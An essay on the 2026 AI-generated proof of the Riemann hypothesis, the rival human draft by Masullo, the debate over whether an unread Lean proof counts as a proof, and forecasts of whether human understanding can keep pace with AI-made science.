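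Within hours, the release prompted Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, to post a draft proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) describes the proof as "all human, with no AI". The draft is 940 pages long, and Masullo told reporters that it took 12 years of work, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been studying the draft for months, and Vakil reported that it looked good so far. They had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing, and to announce the proof after enough people had checked it.

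Some readers much preferred Masullo's proof to Alpöge's. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) planned to read the "merely-a-thousand page" draft rather than "something inscrutable". Eve (2026) wrote that Masullo's proof would give people understanding and not just an answer, as the AI proof does, though Eve did not expect to be able to follow Masullo's.

Torres reports that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by Masullo's own account, the draft is far from ready. A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage doubts that it will work. But Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, also puts little weight on the AI reports, because chatbots often raise serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

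Mathematicians therefore had a correct proof they couldn't read and a readable one that was probably incomplete. A readable proof can also be wrong, as Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was. Competition denied Masullo a year of careful editing and made an unfinished manuscript one side of a public contest between humans and machines. It also brought in readers who reported problems within hours. If the problems are real, Masullo at least learned of them before polishing the manuscript for a year.

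### Whether an unread proof is a proof

Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. De Toffoli and Duede go further and question whether it should be called a proof.

Published proofs leave gaps, assume a lot of background knowledge and often contain small mistakes, yet mathematicians agree about them more firmly than scientists agree about evidence. The usual explanation is that someone could in principle expand a published proof into a formal one, with every inference spelled out. On this view, a published proof is a convenient sketch of the ideal, which is a proof in Lean.

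De Toffoli and Duede favor a different ideal, in which one mathematician can grasp a proof's ideas and share them with another, who can then check them independently. Nobody can do this with 17 million lines of Lean. On their account, people who believe the Riemann hypothesis because Lean checked the proof are relying on a report, however reliable it is.

One answer is that they are not relying on any particular person's report, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check, and dozens of people have. They still have to trust computers and software, as Tymoczko argued about the four-colour theorem, but Prawitz's reply that a computer can be more trustworthy than a person applies here too.

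A commenter on Persiflage's post adds that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups although nobody understands all of its proof, which runs to thousands of pages. The comparison is only partly fair, because different specialists understand different parts of that proof and can explain them to one another. By early December, no specialist had fully explained the main estimate in the Riemann proof.

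A second answer is that the truth of the hypothesis matters even if nobody knows why it holds. SciLogs' *What is the Riemann Hypothesis?* points out that mathematicians have proved many results about primes by assuming the hypothesis. Those results are now theorems. Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers, for example, always gives the right answer if the generalized hypothesis holds, and people can use it without knowing anything about theta lifts.

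This is a strong but incomplete answer, because number theorists also hoped a proof would give them methods they could use on other problems. Until someone explains the main estimate, those methods are mostly available to AI systems that can work directly with the code. Alpöge expects that a still more general version of the hypothesis will be proved with more time, and people could fall further behind if Claude finds that proof too.

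Persiflage accepts that understanding is the goal but thinks Conrad is wrong. Persiflage argues that a proof could once exist only if its author understood it, but that having a proof and understanding it "are clearly two quite different things" now. Persiflage asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash, and, borrowing an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, describes Alpöge as having found a book in an endless library and taken it off the shelf. The post ends, "Now the work on RH can begin." Persiflage later regretted the wording about the library because it makes Alpöge sound too passive.

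One could also object that the problem De Toffoli and Duede describe is temporary. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge expects short arguments fairly soon, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. In the first two weeks, readers quickly explained the easier steps but made much less progress on the estimate, which is consistent with either forecast.

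Even if a readable proof appears next year, De Toffoli and Duede could say that it is the real proof and that the Lean code was excellent evidence that one could exist. The speed of explanation affects how much their distinction matters in practice, but doesn't show that it is wrong. Their argument is weaker as a description of what mathematicians now require. On the day of the release, Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes predicted that if the code passed its checks, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in it, so at least they did not wait for an explanation before believing the theorem.

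### Who did the explaining, and who paid

Anthropic paid for much of the shortening, since Sernau and other employees did it with the company's own model. Universities and volunteers seem to have done most of the outside work. Rubinstein ran his checks on the University of Waterloo's servers, and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked both versions of the proof.

Mathematicians had complained about this kind of arrangement before the proof appeared. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objected to an event at the California Institute of Technology, due to begin on 30 October, where participants would use AI models to work on open problems. Anthropic and OpenAI were to supply $2 million in AI credits. The letter described an "arms race" to be first with famous results that leaves mathematicians to verify and explain them without pay or credit. The Riemann release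 partly fits that description, but the company's own staff cut the code by more than 99% within five days, which made the outsiders' work easier.

AI clearly sped up some of the work. The first substantially simpler proof of the four-colour theorem took 21 years, but Rubinstein had a 164-page guide the day after Alpöge's release, which no one could have written by hand in a day. AI systems are also explaining the background to the public. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) is an interactive introduction to the zeta function that Claude Fable 5.2 made for Casey Dunn of Yale University.

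Some of these explanations are safer to rely on than others. Lean can check Sernau's shortened code, so nobody has to trust Claude's rewriting, but it can't check a written guide. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof, so checking the Lean proof may reveal nothing about the written one. Alpöge avoided this problem by not publishing a written proof. Anyone who writes one with AI's help will have to show separately that it is correct, and for the main estimate that probably means finding a human expert who can follow it.

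## Predictions about human understanding of science, as of December 2026

In May 2026 a reporter asked some number theorists whether they would mind if an AI, rather than a human, settled the Riemann hypothesis. They "just wanted to read the proof", according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Andrew Sutherland added that an AI capable of proving it was "not one I'd want to meet". Six months later he was checking a proof by such an AI, and nobody could yet explain the proof's hardest step.

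By December 2026, several writers had predicted how well human understanding would keep up with AI-made science. They disagreed about whether people would fall behind permanently, and some argued more about what should happen than about what would.

### Scientists as excavators

Carter thinks AI may stop benefiting from human help in science, as it did in chess. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue by a single point in 1997. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers, so people could still add something. By 2017, AlphaZero gained nothing from a human partner. The World Computer Chess Championship ended in 2024 because its organisers saw no research value in making programs stronger. Carter thinks research is now approaching the stage chess had reached in 2005, and doesn't expect it to stay there long.

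Science could also leave people further behind than chess did, because an AI scientist could change the concepts a field uses, while a chess engine can't change the rules of the game. Germ theory and quantum mechanics took a generation or more to win acceptance, and Carter suggests that AI systems could go through such a revolution in months. They might also develop their own conventions. In January 2026 people registered more than 2.5 million AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems, and some of the agents stopped using English. Carter concedes that Moltbook is closer to slop than to science. But if AI systems formed research communities like this, human scientists would shift from creating knowledge to working out what the machines had found.

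Evans and Duede, in *After science* (2025), see the same gap opening, with people's control of nature starting to outpace their understanding of it.

The best objection is Carter's observation that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation, partly because they study chess engines. People kept learning after engines surpassed them, and excavation may turn out to be a good way to learn science too. However, chess players study engines to beat one another in tournaments that ban engines. Scientists face no such ban, so they may have less reason to study AI-made science that they can use without understanding.

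### Research as an industry

*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) gives an economic reason why people might stop learning. In the craft model of research, one person chooses a question, runs the experiments, interprets the results, and teaches students the judgement this work requires. In the pipeline model, AI agents do the separate steps and people supervise. Jeannot's main example is the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that aims to double scientific productivity within ten years.

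A university that trains a scientist waits years for a return, but may then benefit for decades. AI hardware becomes obsolete in three to five years, so its owners need to use it heavily right away. If an AI system can do in hours what a doctoral student does in three years, the university may hire fewer students and buy more computing. Output rises at first, but later fewer scientists know enough to correct the AI. On this account, people could lose their understanding through ordinary budget decisions, even if no AI-made theory were too hard for them.

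This prediction could fail if AI makes each scientist so productive that universities want more of them. Universities also train students for jobs outside research. But Jeannot's argument is more plausible than a prediction that scientists will stop caring about understanding, because it doesn't require anyone to decide that understanding is worthless.

### Usefulness and curiosity

Carter also gives a reason for optimism: "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". A discovery has to pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators before it helps anyone, so whoever wants to use it has a reason to pay for an explanation. Carter calls the AI systems that would write these explanations a "translation layer", and wants public repositories where people can question the findings.

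The claim is too strong if taken literally, as metformin and AI weather models show. A doctor needs to know what a drug treats, how much to give and what can go wrong. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect people to keep instructions and warnings, but less reason to expect them to keep explanations of why a result holds.

The philosopher Brandon Boesch's essay *More-than-human science* (2025) considers Humphreys's automated scenario, in which machines do all the science, and asks what it would mean for people. By Carter's account, Boesch thinks that human curiosity cannot be eradicated and that people would continue to do their own science alongside the machines. Morningside University's *Dr. Brandon Boesch Publishes Essay on AI in Science in Aeon Magazine* explains that he values science for the thinking it involves as well as for its results.

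The physicist Iulia Georgescu reaches a similar view for a different reason in *Science Needs Scientists* (2026). Georgescu argues that a theory is intelligible only to people with the skills to use it, and that they get those skills by doing science. One reader asked why another layer of AI couldn't do what the scientists do. It could probably apply the theory for them, and even tutor them, but they would still have to practise to gain the skills themselves.

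Curiosity is a weak defence against competition, though. The mathematicians who left foliations after Thurston's early theorems were presumably still curious, but they wanted problems they could get credit for solving. Boesch may well be right that some people will always look for explanations, but they might do so as a hobby, after journals and employers have stopped requiring them.

### The case for understanding as an aim

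In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (October 2026), Heidari and Mohseni argue that institutions should keep asking that humans understand AI-made science. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, but hold that durable, collective human understanding would still be an indispensable aim of science. It is collective because no one person has to grasp everything, and durable because each generation has to teach the next.

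They offer three reasons. Understanding is valuable in itself. It lets people notice and correct failures, including failures of the AI they rely on. And a society that can't understand or contest what it relies on can't really govern itself. From this they derive a test with two parts:

1. **Human understanding.** Researchers should delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and keeps the skills to do so.
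2. **Human direction.** Accountable people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

In the phase of research that Heidari and Mohseni call investigation, scientists collect data, run experiments or write proofs. The consequences of using AI in this phase depend on the work. In a systematic review, most of the understanding comes from combining the studies, so AI can search for papers and screen them. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people being studied is the method, so replacing the researcher would change the study. In every field, beginners should work without AI until they are competent. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI's help understood it less well afterwards and saved no significant time.

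The Riemann proof fails the first part of the test because mathematicians can't yet defend its main estimate. Heidari and Mohseni would call the theorem verified but not understood. Other mathematicians could still use it, as long as they stated in their papers that their work depended on a result nobody could explain. Funders would pay for work to explain such results, starting with those that many other findings depend on or that would do serious harm if wrong.

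The strongest objection is that if AI alone could find a cure years sooner, insisting on human-led research would let people die. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment that has passed its trials before anyone understands how it works, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. They add that, in exceptional cases, a democratic decision could let researchers skip the work of understanding during the research itself. But they concede that explaining results that already work takes money away from finding new ones.

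One could also ask why the understanding has to be human. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) want to turn aims such as understanding and curiosity into computable goals that aren't defined around people. Heidari and Mohseni answer that even if AI systems became full members of the scientific community, their understanding would not let people explain or contest anything.

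Enforcement may be the harder problem, because nobody can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before asking a model for one. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want universities to test understanding in examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers, where people have to answer for their work without AI. Their own paper shows why the text alone isn't enough. Heidari discloses that Claude first suggested the wording of the two-part test, which she adopted with minor changes. By the paper's standard, this is fine if the authors can defend it. Universities can test whether the people they hire can defend their work, but AI companies can publish without such a test, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that their recommendations don't bind companies in the same way.

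### Believing that one understands

A label saying "not understood" helps only if scientists know when they don't understand. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, predict that AI will make this harder to judge. They describe three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth.** A scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy believes they understand it much better than they do.
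- **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis, but they are considering only those that AI tools are good at testing.
- **Objectivity.** Scientists think an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its developers and training data.

In experiments, people who looked up explanations online mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students who had AI help with test questions overestimated what they knew. The participants were members of the public and students. Working scientists might be more careful in their own fields, but they often use AI for work outside them.

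The Riemann proof did not create the first illusion, because nobody mistook its code for an explanation. An opaque predictor with excellent scores is more likely to create that illusion, as the orbit network showed, and so is a fluent AI-written explanation that nobody has tested. Messeri and Crockett expect the risk to persist as AI improves, and perhaps to grow as the tools come to seem more human.

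Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, think that varied teams of AI agents could answer such worries. They point to stomach ulcers, which most doctors blamed on excess acid until a few dissenters showed that bacteria were responsible. A community in which everyone reasons alike may drop the right idea too soon, and the same could be true of AI agents. Anthropic's nine research agents did settle on similar ideas unless each began with a different suggestion. Varied teams are a promising answer to the illusion of breadth, but they do less about the illusion of depth, because the agents could explore every hypothesis and people could still wrongly believe that they understand the one that prevails.

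### More papers and slower progress

If scientists mistake output for understanding, AI could slow science down. In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor begin with a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while the available measures of progress stayed flat or fell. For example, 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 had appeared in the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015. Such measures are rough, since prize committees may have become slower to recognise good work.

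Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the growing number of papers is part of what slows scientific progress. Suppose a scientist can read 200 papers a year in a field that publishes 2,000. If AI raises the total to 20,000, the scientist sees 1% of them instead of 10%, and will probably stick to work that is already well known. New ideas are then less likely to be noticed. Producing still more papers doesn't speed up progress when the limit is how much scientists can read.

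Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that accurate predictions will keep bad theories in use. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could always improve their predictions by adding another small circle, called an epicycle, to a planet's path. Narayanan and Kapoor say the Sun-centred model won because it was simpler, not because it was more accurate. Its early versions were no more accurate, but Kepler's was, so better prediction eventually favoured the better theory. An AI model that patches a false theory could delay the switch to a better one, though it wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

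One reader objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay discusses AI much like what existed in July 2025, while the company leaders it answers were talking about far more capable systems. The objection looks stronger now that AI has settled the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, which are major results rather than routine papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor define genuine progress as a breakthrough in understanding, and by their definition an unexplained proof is only a first step. They accept that in fields such as weather forecasting, practical outcomes may matter more than understanding.

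### An economic model of shrinking knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how good advice from AI could destroy the shared knowledge people need. In the model, people need both general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of their own situation, such as when they will need their money, to decide well. Each makes the other more valuable. People who work to learn gain both at once, and some of their general knowledge spreads to the whole community, but they ignore that benefit to others when deciding how hard to work at it. AI advice about their own situation gives them less reason to learn, so less general knowledge reaches the next generation.

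A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how this can reach a tipping point. Let k be the community's general knowledge as a share of its maximum, and let a be the share of personal questions that AI already answers. Suppose learning brings each person a benefit of 10 × k × (1 − a) and takes effort equivalent to 3 units of that benefit. General knowledge recovers while people learn and fades when they stop.

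| Share of personal questions AI answers | People keep learning if general knowledge is above |
|---|---|
| None | 30% of its maximum |
| Half | 60% |
| 80% | No level is high enough |

A community whose knowledge had fallen to half its maximum would recover without AI, but it would lose the rest of its knowledge if AI answered half of people's questions. If AI answered 80%, learning would never be worth more than 2, so everyone would stop learning, even in a community that started with full knowledge.

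Acemoglu and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model if people's effort responds strongly enough to incentives. Each person gains from the advice at first, so nobody has a reason to refuse it. Welfare is generally highest when the AI is only moderately accurate, while better sharing of human knowledge always helps. As evidence for this mechanism, they cite the fall in activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, after programmers turned to AI.

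The MIT Stone Center's summary of the model describes a drastic remedy: a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Competition between countries would make this very difficult, because a country that capped its AI's accuracy would give an advantage to any country that didn't.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model treats each generation as identical people who make one choice about effort, with no overlap between generations. Real communities have older members who know things and want to pass them on, which Robbins argues would change the model's main results about stability. The objection is good, but Jeannot's prediction weakens it, because experienced scientists can't pass on much if universities stop hiring students.

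The model also fits science less well than it fits household finance. Governments and universities pay scientists to produce general knowledge, which partly corrects for people's failure to consider how others benefit. AI now produces new mathematics as well as advice. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI-generated data and find that some general knowledge then survives the collapse. In science, total knowledge could grow while the part that people understand shrinks.

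### Surveys and forecasts

The available numbers mostly describe how much scientists use AI. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports about 80,000 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than in 2024. Estimates from September 2024 suggest that AI helped write up to 22% of papers in computer science and about 9% in mathematics. These figures don't measure whether the scientists understood their results. Boesch mentions a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could replace people in every job within a century, but people might still understand the science, since a machine able to do every job might also be very good at explaining it.

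Forecasting sites come closer to the question, though only through their rules for what counts as a solution:

| Question | Forecast | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| When will an AI "operating independently" settle a Millennium Prize Problem? | Median of August 2035, from 18 forecasters in August 2025 | Publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal |
| Will AI solve one of 129 major conjectures before 2027? | 29% in April 2026 | Acceptance by most of the mathematical community |

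The first question is Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*, which opened in October 2024, and the second is Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* Neither is about whether anyone can read the proof. The first question could stay open long after mathematicians had accepted a result, because journal referees might insist on a readable version. The second might not require understanding, since a check in Lean could be enough for most mathematicians to accept a proof.

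Forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, 33 years too late. Only 21 people had made forecasts on that set of problems, but such a large error is a reason to ask how each prediction would change if AI keeps advancing faster than people expect.

### What faster AI progress would change

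Faster progress gives laboratories quicker rivals, which makes waiting for an explanation more costly. It should also improve the explanations that AI can write. These two effects often pull in opposite directions:

| Prediction | Effect of faster rivals | Effect of better AI explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists excavate what AI has found | New findings bury the old ones sooner | Excavation gets quicker |
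| Universities train fewer scientists | More pressure to buy computing instead | Training gets cheaper |
| Users insist on interpretation | Companies skip whatever customers and regulators don't demand | Explaining adds little to the price |
| Curious people keep looking for explanations | They get less credit for finding them | More people can follow the answers |
| Institutions treat understanding as an aim | More findings stay verified but not understood | People can clear the backlog faster |
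| Scientists overestimate their understanding | They have less time to test themselves | Fluent text makes the illusion more likely |
| Extra output slows science | More papers compete for the same readers | Readers find the important ones more easily |
| Shared knowledge shrinks | Companies release accurate advice sooner | Teaching may help, but ready answers discourage learning |

The balance depends on how much of the explaining a person has to do. In the worked example of a race, a laboratory needed 20 days to explain its result and lost an average of 20 by waiting. Suppose that drafting takes 15 of those days and that a person needs the other 5 to learn the argument well enough to defend it. If AI makes the drafting and the rival ten times faster, explaining takes 6.5 days, but the rival will finish within 10. The average loss from waiting rises to 65. AI would also have to cut the person's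 learning time to half a day to bring the loss back to 20.

So far writing has sped up more than learning, as Rubinstein's quick guide to the still unexplained Riemann proof shows.
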